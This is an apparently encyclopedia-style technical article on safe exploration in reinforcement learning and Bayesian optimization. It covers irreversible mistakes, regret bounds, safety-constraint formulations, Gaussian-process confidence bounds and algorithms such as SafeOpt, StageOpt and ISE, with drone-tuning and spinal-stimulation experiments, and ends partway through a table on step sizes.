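# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimization when a mistake cannot be undone

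## The problem: learning by trial when some trials are final

Safe exploration is the study of how a machine can learn by trial and error when some errors would do irreparable damage. The subject draws on two fields. In reinforcement learning, a program takes a series of actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more. In Bayesian optimization, a program searches for the best setting of a process that takes a lot of time or money to test, such as the gait of a walking robot, and uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose which setting to test next. Methods in both fields usually assume that a bad trial does little harm and that the learner can recover from it. A catastrophe is an outcome that no later trial can make up for. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking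 for Help*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving well afterwards.

### A drone with two gains

One small experiment can illustrate most of the vocabulary. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned the controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. The controller steered the drone along one axis. It multiplied the drone's speed and its distance from the target by separate numbers, called gains, and added the results to set the drone's tilt angle. The learner, the program that did the tuning, could choose among 10,000 pairs of gains, some of them certain to crash the drone. It began with a pair that made the drone fly badly but kept it stable. Suppose there is only one drone and a crash destroys it.

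A query is one trial on the real system, here a five-second flight in which the drone has to move one metre. The reward is the score for that flight. A query is unsafe if its safety value is below a safety threshold h, and the distance between the two is the safety margin. Berkenkamp and his co-authors used the score as the safety value too, reasoning that an unstable drone flies badly enough to score low. They could not set h at the starting controller's score, because the program could then never have certified any neighbouring pair as safe.

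In 30 flights the program found much better gains, and no flight performed below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with the gains (0.1, 0.1), because the model was least certain there and a measurement would have been most informative. Those gains make the controller unstable, so with a single drone the search would have ended there.

Reinforcement learning models the flight moment by moment. At each instant the drone is in some state (its position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation), and the controller takes an action (the tilt it commands). A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, so each pair of gains defines a policy. A Markov decision process describes such a system mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, an expected reward and the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities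 depend only on the current state and action. The wreck is also a state, and no action leads out of it.

Theorists measure a learner's performance by regret, the reward lost compared with the best choice or a specified comparison policy. If the best policy earns ρ per step on average, the regret after T steps is Tρ minus the total reward the learner collected. A good learner has sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T. For instance, if regret grows like the square root of T, the learner has lost about 100 units after 10,000 steps and about 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Regret counts mistakes made while learning in full, so it seems like the right measure for a learner that has to behave well from the start, but it relies on an unstated assumption.

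### What the usual guarantees rest on

In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) proved a standard regret bound for UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm. UCRL2 keeps the set of all Markov decision processes that are statistically compatible with the data so far, picks the most favourable one, and acts as if it were true. It tries actions it has rarely tried before because they could still be very good. With S states and A actions, its regret after T steps is at most of the order of D·S·√(A·T), ignoring logarithmic factors.

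The D in this bound is the diameter, the largest average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from any one state to any other. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner explain in the conference version of that paper that D has to appear because an exploratory action may land the learner in a bad part of the system, and getting back to a good part may take about D steps. If a state has no way out, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

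A cleverer algorithm cannot simply explore less, either. The same paper proves a lower bound using a system where one action is slightly better than the others. To achieve low regret without prior knowledge, any algorithm must try a large share of the actions many times to find the better one. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of that action's advantage.

Learning by trial is acceptable under the ergodicity assumption, which holds that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is final. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe this as assuming that any mistake can be forgiven eventually. They complain that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They give the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover after crashing.

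Papers define "ergodic" differently. In *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) call a system ergodic only if every state is reachable under every policy, and "communicating" if each state is reachable under some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel use "ergodic" for the second, weaker condition. The drone example meets neither condition.

There are two common ways to restore the guarantee, but neither deals with mistakes that cannot be undone. One is to reset the learner at regular intervals, which for the drone means a new aircraft for every batch of flights. The other is to compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that measure, a wrecked drone performs as well as possible from then on, since every action earns it the same reward. Other algorithms have the same problem as UCRL2. A trap is a state that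 the learner can enter but not leave, and that permanently lowers its reward. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general settings eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Two doors

A standard example shows that no algorithm can fix this. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits it to a 2005 work by Hutter, and Osband and Van Roy give the version used here. The learner stands in a hall with two doors. One door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to a room that gives 0 forever. Neither room has an exit. The good room is behind the left door in world 1 and behind the right door in world 2, and the two worlds look identical until the learner opens a door.

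Any rule that chooses a door using only past data opens the left door with the same probability p in both worlds, because before the first choice there are no data that distinguish them. Over T steps, its expected regret in world 1 is (1 − p)T, because it chooses the wrong door with probability 1 − p and then loses 1 at every step. In world 2 its expected regret is pT. These sum to T for any p, so expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. If the worlds are equally likely, every such rule, including a coin toss, has an expected regret of exactly T/2, which is 500 over a thousand steps.

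The learner in this example may know everything about the building except which door is which. More computing power or a longer horizon would not help it, because the first choice determines every later step.

If the learner can also stay in the hall and earn 0.5 per step, it has a safe option. But staying earns 0.5 less per step than the good room in both worlds, so regret still grows in proportion to T. The learner also finds out nothing about which room is good. Returning the learner to the hall every hundred steps would turn this hopeless problem into a trivial one. The learner could open a door at random, lose at most a hundred units if it was unlucky, and choose correctly from then on.

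### Where a guarantee can come from

The learner needs a way to tell safe doors from fatal ones without opening a fatal one. Plaut and colleagues sort the literature by whether it assumes that all errors are recoverable, that the learner has prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help. The first assumption is false for a real catastrophe, so a guarantee of safety must rest on knowledge that somebody had before the fatal trial. Researchers have supplied this knowledge in five main forms.

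The simplest form of prior knowledge is a seed set, a collection of settings known to be safe before learning begins. In the drone experiment, it held a single pair of gains. A seed set alone only lets the learner repeat those settings, so methods usually add a smoothness assumption, that neighbouring settings have similar safety values. A flight with one pair of gains then gives evidence about nearby pairs that nobody has flown. This assumption suits gains because they vary continuously, unlike a choice between two doors. SafeOpt, the algorithm used in the drone experiment, combines a seed set with the smoothness assumption.

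A model is a set of equations for how the system moves, with limits on how wrong they may be. A learner can use it to identify a fatal action that no one has tried, though Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the equations and limits must be available in advance and accurate enough for the safety proof to hold. A baseline policy is a policy already in use whose performance or safety is known, so the learner can fall back on it and compare its own policy with it.

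A mentor is a trusted agent that the learner can ask what to do. Plaut and his co-authors count this help separately from prior knowledge because the learner itself may start out knowing nothing, even though the mentor must know which action to take.

People who practise dangerous skills rely on this kind of knowledge without naming it. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice learning to fly a radio-controlled helicopter. He spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts, then puts it straight back down, and for a long time he stays low enough that it would land safely if he cut the power. He has not tested what happens at thirty metres, because he already knows enough about falling to avoid it.

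Algorithms often need several kinds of knowledge at once. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) discuss two methods that provably satisfy safety constraints that the learner does not initially know. Both assume that the learner starts with a policy that satisfies the constraints by a margin, that it is reset periodically, and that it observes the safety costs. Such a guarantee can be correct but not apply to a lone drone, which may not meet these assumptions.

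### Four strengths of safety constraint

Safety requirements differ greatly in what they allow to happen to the drone. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven mathematical versions. For errors that cannot be undone, four levels of strictness capture most of the differences that matter.

The mildest safety requirement is a limit on expected total cost. The designer assigns a cost to each undesirable event and requires that a policy's total cost, averaged over many repetitions, stay below a chosen limit. A Markov decision process with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). This constraint suits battery wear or noise, where a good flight can offset a bad one. But if a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05 per flight, the constraint permits losing a drone on one flight in twenty, on average.

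If the cost counts only unsafe events and does not discount later ones, a cap on the expected cost also caps the probability that any unsafe event occurs, because the expected count is at least as large as that probability. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to relate the two kinds of constraint. But the cap covers only one policy over one episode. A learner that flies thirty times, with an independent 5 per cent risk of losing the drone on each flight, has about a 79 per cent chance of losing it.

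A second strength of requirement keeps a running total above a floor, so that the rewards so far are always at least, say, 90 per cent of what the baseline policy would have earned by then. Moldovan and Abbeel, in a workshop paper also called *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a similar case in which a chemical plant experiments with its process settings while expected revenue must keep covering expenses. A learner under such a rule can build up a surplus and then use it to cover a risky trial. The survey by Wachi and colleagues includes the corresponding rule for costs, where capping the running total is equivalent to requiring each new cost to fit within the remaining budget. This is stricter than limiting an average over hypothetical runs, because the limit must hold in the run that actually happens. But it still treats harm as something that enough reward can offset.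 A surplus might cover a drone crash counted as the price of a replacement, but a crash that can be made good that way was never a catastrophe, and no surplus could cover one counted as the loss of everything the drone would ever have earned.

The third requirement is that all queries in the run be safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability allowed for the whole run. Holding each of thirty flights to a risk of 0.05/30, or about 0.17 per cent, keeps the total risk at or below 5 per cent, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. Plaut, Zhu and Russell express the chance of surviving the run as the product of each step's chance of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A learner's average loss per step can go to zero while its chance of surviving the run also goes to zero. A "joint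 chance constraint", common in control theory, is similar but usually applies to one episode of one fixed policy, so a reader has to check which period a quoted probability covers.

The strictest requirement is that every query be certain to be safe, assuming the model is correct. A designer can meet it with a trustworthy model and firm limits on disturbances such as gusts of wind. The corresponding requirement for a learner that moves through an environment is a guaranteed way back from everywhere it goes. Moldovan and Abbeel thought this too restrictive for most environments, because there is nearly always a tiny chance of a run of bad luck that breaks the system.

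For the single drone, requiring safety with certainty and requiring it with high probability over the whole run are both suitable, because under either criterion one unsafe query makes the whole run a failure. A limit on expected cost is suitable only if the cost measures the probability of catastrophe and the limit covers all the learning. A running floor on performance is suitable only if it counts the full loss from a crash.

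Safe optimization requires every setting tried to satisfy the constraints, whereas ordinary constrained optimization requires this only of the final answer. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) distinguishes feasibility constraints from safety constraints by the consequences of breaking them. A setting that breaks a feasibility constraint is useless, like a controller that demands more tilt than the software accepts, while one that breaks a safety constraint can wreck equipment or kill someone. The paper gives each problem a limit on the number of failures allowed. This limit can be fairly large if a failure is the crash of a computer simulation, but in much of the literature it is zero. An unsafe trial may also yield no measurement beyond the fact that it failed, so the learner does not find out by how much it violated the constraint.

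Reinforcement learning algorithms divide in the same way into those that guarantee safety during training and those that guarantee it only after convergence, when learning is over. According to Wachi and his co-authors, methods based on cumulative cost usually belong to the second group. Such a method can be adequate if training takes place in a good simulator, but not if it takes place on the only drone, which could be destroyed before the policy becomes safe.

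### Predicting an untried setting

To certify a query in advance, the learner has to say something about a setting nobody has tried, and two tools do most of this work. The plainer one is the Lipschitz constant, an upper bound L on how fast a function can change per unit of distance. If f is the safety value and d the distance between two settings x and x′, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

Suppose a flight shows a safety value at least 6 points above h, and L is 100 points per unit of gain. Then every pair of gains within 0.06 of the tested one is safe. The reasoning involves no probability, but it depends entirely on L being right.

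Measurements are noisy, however, so they seldom give the exact value of f, even at settings the learner has flown. The learner therefore uses confidence bounds, a lower and an upper value between which f(x) lies with high probability. Kim and his co-authors give the usual safety test, in which an untried setting counts as safe if the lower bound at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two settings, is at least h.

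The other tool, a Gaussian process, supplies such bounds everywhere at once. It is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values at any finite collection of settings jointly follow a normal distribution. The designer chooses a kernel k, a formula for how strongly the values at two settings should vary together, typically a lot when the settings are close and hardly at all when they are far apart. After n flights with measured scores y, and with the average score set to zero beforehand, the prediction at a setting a has a mean μ(a) and a variance σ²(a):

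μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(a)

Here k(a) lists the kernel values between a and each setting already flown, K holds the kernel values among the flown settings, s² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean μ(a) is a weighted sum of the scores seen so far. The posterior standard deviation σ(a), the square root of the variance, is the error bar. The scores y do not appear in the second formula, so the width of the error bar depends on which settings the drone has flown, not on how well it flew.

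For the drone, Berkenkamp and his co-authors used the common Matérn kernel and set its length-scale, the distance over which values stay related, to 0.05 for each gain. If the score of one flight is measured without error and one gain is then changed by 0.01, the predicted score is 95 per cent of the measured one, and the standard deviation is 31 per cent of its original size. For a change of 0.05, the figures are 48 and 88 per cent. For a change of 0.15, the learner gets practically no information from the flight.

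The confidence bounds are then μ(a) − βσ(a) and μ(a) + βσ(a), where β sets how cautious the learner is. The drone experiment used β = 2. If the Gaussian process describes the drone correctly, the true value at a given setting falls below the lower bound about 2.3 per cent of the time. Keeping the overall risk across thirty flights to 5 per cent would require a much lower risk of 0.17 per cent per flight, so the experiment's clean record was partly due to flights well above the threshold, or to luck. Any errors in the kernel also affect the error bars. Berkenkamp and his co-authors advise erring towards large variances and short length-scales when in doubt, and accept that the learner will then need more flights.

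## SafeOpt: sampling only where safety is certified

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm behind the drone experiment, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They intended it for tasks such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice hurts the patient. SafeOpt looks for the best setting while testing only settings in the safe set, which are those that the data and the assumptions together certify as safe.

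SafeOpt assumes that testing one setting does not change what the next test will find. This assumption suits a drone that somebody carries back to the starting point after each flight, but not one that must carry on from wherever it ended up. Sui and colleagues chose this narrower problem because it allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than a Markov decision process does.

### How the algorithm picks a query

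The designer supplies a finite list of settings D, a kernel, a Lipschitz constant L, a seed set S₀ and a safety threshold h. In the original version, one function f is both the reward and the safety value, as it was for the drone.

Before query t, the Gaussian process gives an interval for f at every setting:

Qₜ(x) = [μₜ₋₁(x) − √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + √βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x)]

SafeOpt then intersects this interval with all the earlier ones, Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x). The initial interval C₀(x) is [h, ∞) for settings in the seed set and all real numbers for the rest. Cₜ(x) has lower bound ℓₜ(x), upper bound uₜ(x) and width wₜ(x). Each interval lies within the previous one, so a certified setting stays certified. But if an interval misses the true value once, all later intervals for that setting miss it too.

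The safe set grows by the usual safety test, here called the Lipschitz test: x′ joins Sₜ if some already certified x satisfies

ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt looks for two kinds of setting. A potential expander is a certified x for which at least one uncertified x′ satisfies uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, so the safe set would grow if f(x) turned out to be as high as the data still allow. A potential maximizer is a certified x whose upper bound uₜ(x) is at least as high as the best lower bound anywhere in the safe set, so it could still be the best setting. SafeOpt tests the setting with the widest interval from either group.

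Suppose the drone has a single gain, adjustable in steps of 0.01, with h at zero and L at 100 points per unit of gain. After a few flights, the interval at the starting gain is 4 to 9. The lower bound certifies every gain up to 0.04 away. The upper bound would certify gains up to 0.09 away, so the starting gain is a potential expander and worth flying again. Further flights narrow the interval to between 6 and 6.8. The lower bound now certifies gains up to 0.06 away, and even the upper bound would not certify the next one, 0.07 away, so the starting gain is no longer an expander. The drone has never flown with the gains at the new edge, so their intervals are wide, and the next query will probably be one of them.

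A run therefore goes in stages. For several queries, the safe set stays the same while the groups of expanders and maximizers shrink. Once there is enough evidence to certify another setting as safe, both groups may grow again. The designer can stop once no interval in either group is wider than a chosen accuracy ε. SafeOpt then recommends the certified setting with the highest lower bound.

### The best reachable setting

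A learner that may never test an unsafe setting cannot promise to find the global optimum of f. The best gains might lie in a region that no chain of safe tests leads to. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting that a careful learner could reach from the seed set, and they define reachability with an operator. If S is a set of settings where the learner knows f to within ε, then

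R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

This is everything the learner could certify in one step from S. Applying the operator again gives what it could certify in two steps, and so on. Since D is finite, the set eventually stops growing, and the final set is the closure R̄_ε(S₀). The benchmark f*_ε is the maximum of f over that closure.

The benchmark is fair because it does not require information that only an unsafe query could have given. But it depends on how the learner extrapolates. Sui and colleagues write that no algorithm able to learn f only to within ε could certify anything outside the closure. This is true of an algorithm that extrapolates with L alone. A kernel also provides information about untried settings, so a method that certifies settings directly from the Gaussian process may reach some that the Lipschitz test would not.

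### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of the SafeOpt paper assumes that the seed set is nonempty and contains only safe points, that L is a valid Lipschitz constant for f, and that the measurement noise has zero mean and a fixed bound. It also assumes that the squared RKHS norm of f is at most B.

The RKHS norm measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. If the kernel correlates the values at two settings at 0.9, a function can equal 1 at both with a squared norm of about 1.05. A function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a squared norm of at least 20, because it changes much faster than the kernel implies. For the usual kernels, the norm is always finite on a finite list of settings, so the hard part is choosing a B that is large enough. It may not be possible to know B or L in advance.

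The interval widths then follow from

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ),

where δ is the failure probability and γₜ is the largest amount of information that t measurements could give about f. For common kernels γₜ grows more slowly than t. With these choices, two things hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every query in the run is safe, and from query t* onwards the recommended setting is within ε of f*_ε. The number t* is the smallest that satisfies

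t* / (βₜ* γₜ*) ≥ C · (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²,

where |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of reachable settings and C depends only on the noise. Halving ε at least quadruples the number of queries needed, and doubling the reachable set roughly doubles it or worse.

The proof of safety is short. Choosing β as above makes the intervals correct for every setting and every query with probability at least 1 − δ. If they are correct and x is safe, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for any x′ that passes the test. So every certified setting is safe, by induction from the seed set.

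The argument for optimality starts with a stretch of queries during which the safe set does not grow. SafeOpt keeps testing the most uncertain useful setting, and only limited information about f is available, so the widest interval in the pool must shrink, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of queries. Eventually every interval in the pool is narrower than ε. If a reachable setting x′ is still uncertified at that point, some certified x satisfies f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. The upper bound at x is at least f(x), so x counts as an expander and its interval is narrower than ε. Its lower bound is therefore at least f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x′. So the safe set must have grown, unless every reachable setting was already certified. It can grow at most once for each reachable setting, which gives the factor |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1.

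With B = 1, γ = 5, δ = 5 per cent and a noise standard deviation of 0.4, on a scale where the kernel's standard deviation is 1, the formula gives intervals of about 627 standard deviations on either side of the mean at the thirtieth query. The drone experiment used 2. If 2,500 settings are reachable and ε is 0.1, the theorem guarantees a near-optimal setting only after about 370 trillion queries, even if γ stays at 5. The safety guarantee applies from the first query, but with intervals that wide the learner would hardly ever certify a new setting as safe.

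Much of that caution came from the mathematics available in 2015. Later papers use a sharper result by Chowdhury and Gopalan, which gives intervals of about 2.7 standard deviations for the same numbers. This formula still contains B, so it is only as reliable as the value used for B.

The guarantee also concerns f(x), the expected outcome at a setting, which leaves out noise. An error in the camera that tracks the drone doesn't affect safety, but a gust of wind can still wreck the drone at a setting whose expected score is above h. When failure would be catastrophic, the designer has to include such variation in the safety value or raise the threshold to leave room for it.

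Sui and colleagues mention a variant that certifies a setting if it passes the Lipschitz test or if its own lower bound is at least h. They can prove a version of the theorem for this variant, in which the size of the whole list replaces the number of reachable settings. They add that in practice one can drop L and rely on the Gaussian process. Berkenkamp and colleagues did this for the drone because L was one more number to tune.

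### Tests on simulated and stored data

The first test matched the assumptions exactly. Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a 50 × 50 grid. For each function, they started the search from 100 random safe seeds, with 100 queries per run. They estimated L from the slopes of several random functions of the same kind. They compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that always tests the setting with the highest upper bound and ignores safety, and with Safe-UCB, which applies the same rule inside the safe set.

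SafeOpt had lower regret than Safe-UCB on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because reaching a better region required testing settings that were safe but scored poorly, and its selection rule passed over them. GP-UCB did better than the reachable optimum because it could test unsafe settings on the way to higher peaks, and a number of its queries were unsafe. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were very unlikely to test anything below the safety threshold.

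The second test used MovieLens, which contains 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films. A recommendation was unsafe if the user had rated the film below a threshold, set at the average of all ratings. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had already rated, and received the stored rating as feedback. For one user, starting from *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four picks were *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all rated above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth pick, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was rated below it.

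The third test used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. The researchers fitted the kernel to these recordings. A configuration counted as unsafe if the muscle response was too weak, since bad configurations set back rehabilitation and are often painful.

Both tests replayed stored data, so SafeOpt's choices were never tried on a viewer or an animal. The kernel was also fitted to hundreds of recorded stimulations, which a new patient would not have. Sui and colleagues write that the two cautious algorithms made unsafe film recommendations "only very rarely", and they report similar observations for the rats. Rare failures are consistent with a guarantee that allows a failure probability δ, but they could also come from a model that does not quite fit, since film ratings are whole numbers and need not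 follow a Gaussian process.

### Several constraints

Using the reward as the safety value worked for the drone's simple controller but failed for a more sophisticated one. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) tuned a nonlinear controller with two parameters: a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone tries to reach its target, and a damping ratio, which limits overshooting. They scored each flight by how closely the drone followed the commanded position. With safety defined by that score alone, the algorithm moved towards ever more aggressive settings, which track the target well but also amplify measurement noise. The researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash.

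This could happen even if the confidence intervals were correct. The certificate covered tracking accuracy, which did not capture what makes a drone crash. Improving the search could not have helped, because the learner was never measuring the risk of a crash.

Their remedy, SafeOpt-MC, separates safety from reward by giving each safety requirement its own function gᵢ, which must stay at or above zero. A Gaussian process models all the functions together. A setting joins the safe set only if it passes the Lipschitz test for every constraint, though it may satisfy the test through different neighbours for different constraints. The algorithm identifies potential maximizers from the reward and potential expanders from the constraints, then tests whichever of these settings has the widest confidence interval for any of the functions. The guarantee has the same form as before but covers all constraints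 at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that it would hold even if an adversary chose the functions, as long as their RKHS norm stayed within B.

The repeat of the drone experiment included a limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity, because a drone about to lose control tends to oscillate. The algorithm now stopped short of the aggressive settings and tried stronger damping, which allowed somewhat faster responses within the limit. In another trial, the drone flew a circle with a radius of one metre at 1 metre per second, with an additional limit of 0.2 metres on its average deviation from the path. All the settings the algorithm tried met both limits.

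The researchers then treated speed as a context, a variable that affects the outcome but that the algorithm doesn't control. Flights at one speed gave evidence about nearby speeds, and by always choosing the highest speed with a known safe setting, they reached 1.8 metres per second. The guarantee for contexts holds only if every context that comes up has at least one certified setting. If the context is weather or battery level, conditions may arise for which no setting is certified, and the paper suggests the algorithm could then stop and ask an expert.

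All these flights used a practical version of the algorithm that omits L and determines what is safe from the Gaussian process's lower bounds alone. The safety half of the theorem still holds, but it becomes difficult to prove that the learner will explore everything reachable. The paper also allows a constant β, which roughly limits the failure probability of each query instead of the whole run.

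SafeOpt-MC remains a standard baseline. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compares a newer method with it on tilt and beamwidth settings in 15 simulated networks, using 10 starting points per network and 60 queries per run. The paper reports that the newer method is more sample-efficient. It also describes how lengthening the kernel's length-scale widens the safe set and increases exploration but raises the risk of picking an unsafe setting.

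### Expanding first and optimizing afterwards

SafeOpt compares uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about reward to decide what to test next. This is awkward if the two are on different scales, such as temperature and gripping force. StageOpt, introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), avoids the comparison by working in two phases. It first queries the most uncertain potential expander until the safe set stops growing, then runs an ordinary optimizer such as GP-UCB inside that set. Its safety certificate is the same as SafeOpt's. A doctor could use the first phase to ask a patient only whether a stimulation is comfortable, and measure its benefit later.

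In simulations on a 25 × 25 grid, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. Constrained expected improvement, another method tested, controls the risk of each query separately. Matching an overall failure probability of 10 per cent over 100 queries required a limit of 0.1 per cent per query, and under that limit the method failed to find the optimum.

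They then used StageOpt with a tetraplegic patient over ten weeks and 564 trials. In each trial, an implant with 32 electrodes delivered one pattern of stimulation while the patient tried to grip. A version of StageOpt that learns from preferences between pairs of trials chose the patterns, and the researchers searched exhaustively over a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. After about 400, the patterns it chose clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. Sui and colleagues report that StageOpt never sampled an unsafe pattern.

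This is much better evidence than replayed recordings, but it comes from one patient. Even if the 564 trials had been independent, finding no unsafe ones would only rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate above about one in 190. The comparison with the physicians is also uncertain, because some of the late improvement could be recovery or practice. StageOpt assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same, but the ten weeks of gripping exercises were meant to change it.

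### Asking which query says most about safety

SafeOpt and StageOpt go through a finite list of settings, and both use the width of an interval as a stand-in for how much a query would teach. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, measure the second quantity directly. For an untested setting z, the Gaussian process gives a probability p that z is unsafe. The entropy

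H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

expresses how open the question is. It is highest, at 0.693, when p is one half. If the mean is two standard deviations above the threshold, p is 2.3 per cent and the entropy drops to 0.109. The method, called ISE, considers every pair of a certified setting x and any other setting z, and works out by how much a measurement at x would reduce H(z) on average. It then tests the x from the best pair.

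That average has no exact formula, so the researchers replace the entropy by

H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π ln 2)),

with the threshold at zero, which makes the average easy to compute. In the example just given, the approximation yields 0.110. An error here affects only which certified setting the learner tests next. The certificate itself still depends on the lower bounds of the Gaussian process.

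ISE needs neither a list of settings nor a Lipschitz constant L, and the experiments show how a badly chosen L harms StageOpt's performance. On 100 random functions of two variables, ISE certified at least as much of the space as StageOpt did with any tested value of L, and StageOpt's results depended heavily on that value. Another experiment used the function e^(−x) + 0.05, which is far above the threshold on one side and approaches it on the other. StageOpt counted almost every setting as an expander when L was too small, so it wasted queries where safety was not in doubt. When L was too large, it ran out of expanders and stopped exploring. The methods had comparable rates of safety violations on the random functions, and all used β = 2, which limits only the risk per query.

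The 2022 theorem is weaker than SafeOpt's. It shows that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it will vanish, but it does not establish how much of the reachable region the learner will have certified by then. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) supplies that missing guarantee. It defines the reachable set without L, as the settings that every Gaussian process whose intervals contain the true function would come to certify, starting from the seed set and reducing its uncertainty step by step.

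They also add optimization. At each step, their algorithm compares the best query for learning about safety with the best query for learning the value of the optimum, and makes the one that yields more information. Both gains are in the same units, so StageOpt's objection to SafeOpt does not apply. With high probability, the algorithm certifies the whole reachable set and identifies the best value in it. The paper shows why both kinds of query are needed with an example in which the true optimum lies beyond the right edge of the safe set, but the reward at that edge is low. A search that chooses queries only to learn about the optimum keeps testing near the left edge and never reaches the optimum.

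### Many parameters

A grid with 50 values per parameter has 2,500 points for two parameters, 312 million for five and about 10¹⁷ for ten. Bottero and colleagues say that this makes methods like SafeOpt difficult to apply already above three dimensions. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that it is hard to specify a suitable Gaussian process for a function of many variables. More computing power would help with the grid, but it would not help the designer determine how quickly safety can change in a ten-dimensional space.

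ISE avoids the grid, but it searches over pairs of settings, which doubles the number of dimensions. Bottero and colleagues ran it on a five-variable function with a real unsafe region, and it steadily enlarged the safe set. For nine and ten variables, they searched along one randomly chosen line at a time, an idea from LineBO (Kirschner et al., 2019). ISE got closer to the optimum than its competitors, partly because it accounts for where measurements are noisier. However, the function printed in the paper for this test is a sum of positive terms, so it never falls below the threshold of zero, and the methods had no unsafe settings to avoid. The test measured how fast they certify safe settings.

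Searches that do not certify each query can handle far more parameters. *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Jing, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on benchmarks with up to 100 dimensions. The method adds a penalty for violating the constraints to its model of the objective, then alternates between moving downhill on that model and exploring where it is uncertain. The paper proves that the search approaches a point satisfying the standard conditions for a constrained optimum, at a rate that depends polynomially on the number of dimensions, whereas the bounds for global search typically grow exponentially. The proof does not rule out unsafe queries along the way. An engineer could use such a method to find promising gains for the drone in a simulator, where unsafe queries use only computing time, but would still need a certificate before flying the drone with them.

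## How far the next trial may go

An engineer who has a certificate for one pair of gains still has to decide how different the next pair may be. Rearranging SafeOpt's Lipschitz test gives the answer. A setting x′ passes the test if ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, so the farthest setting that x can certify is at distance

(ℓ(x) − h) / L.

The numerator is the certified margin, the part of the safety margin that the data have already established. The whole expression is the distance within which the safety value cannot fall below h, even if it drops as fast as L allows.

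### Steps that shrink with the margin

The step is proportional to the margin, so a learner heading for the edge of the safe region slows down as it gets closer. The following arithmetic comes from the test itself and from no paper. Let the measurements be exact, and let the safety value fall by s for each unit travelled towards the edge. A full step from a point with margin m has length m/L and uses up s · m/L of the margin, which leaves

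m · (1 − s/L).

Each further full step multiplies the margin by the same factor. If the margin starts at 1 and s = 1, the edge is at distance 1, and the outcome depends on the L that the designer chose:

| Assumed L | Length of first step | Margin after first step | Steps until the margin is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | −0.25 | the first step is unsafe |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
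| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 29 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 299 |

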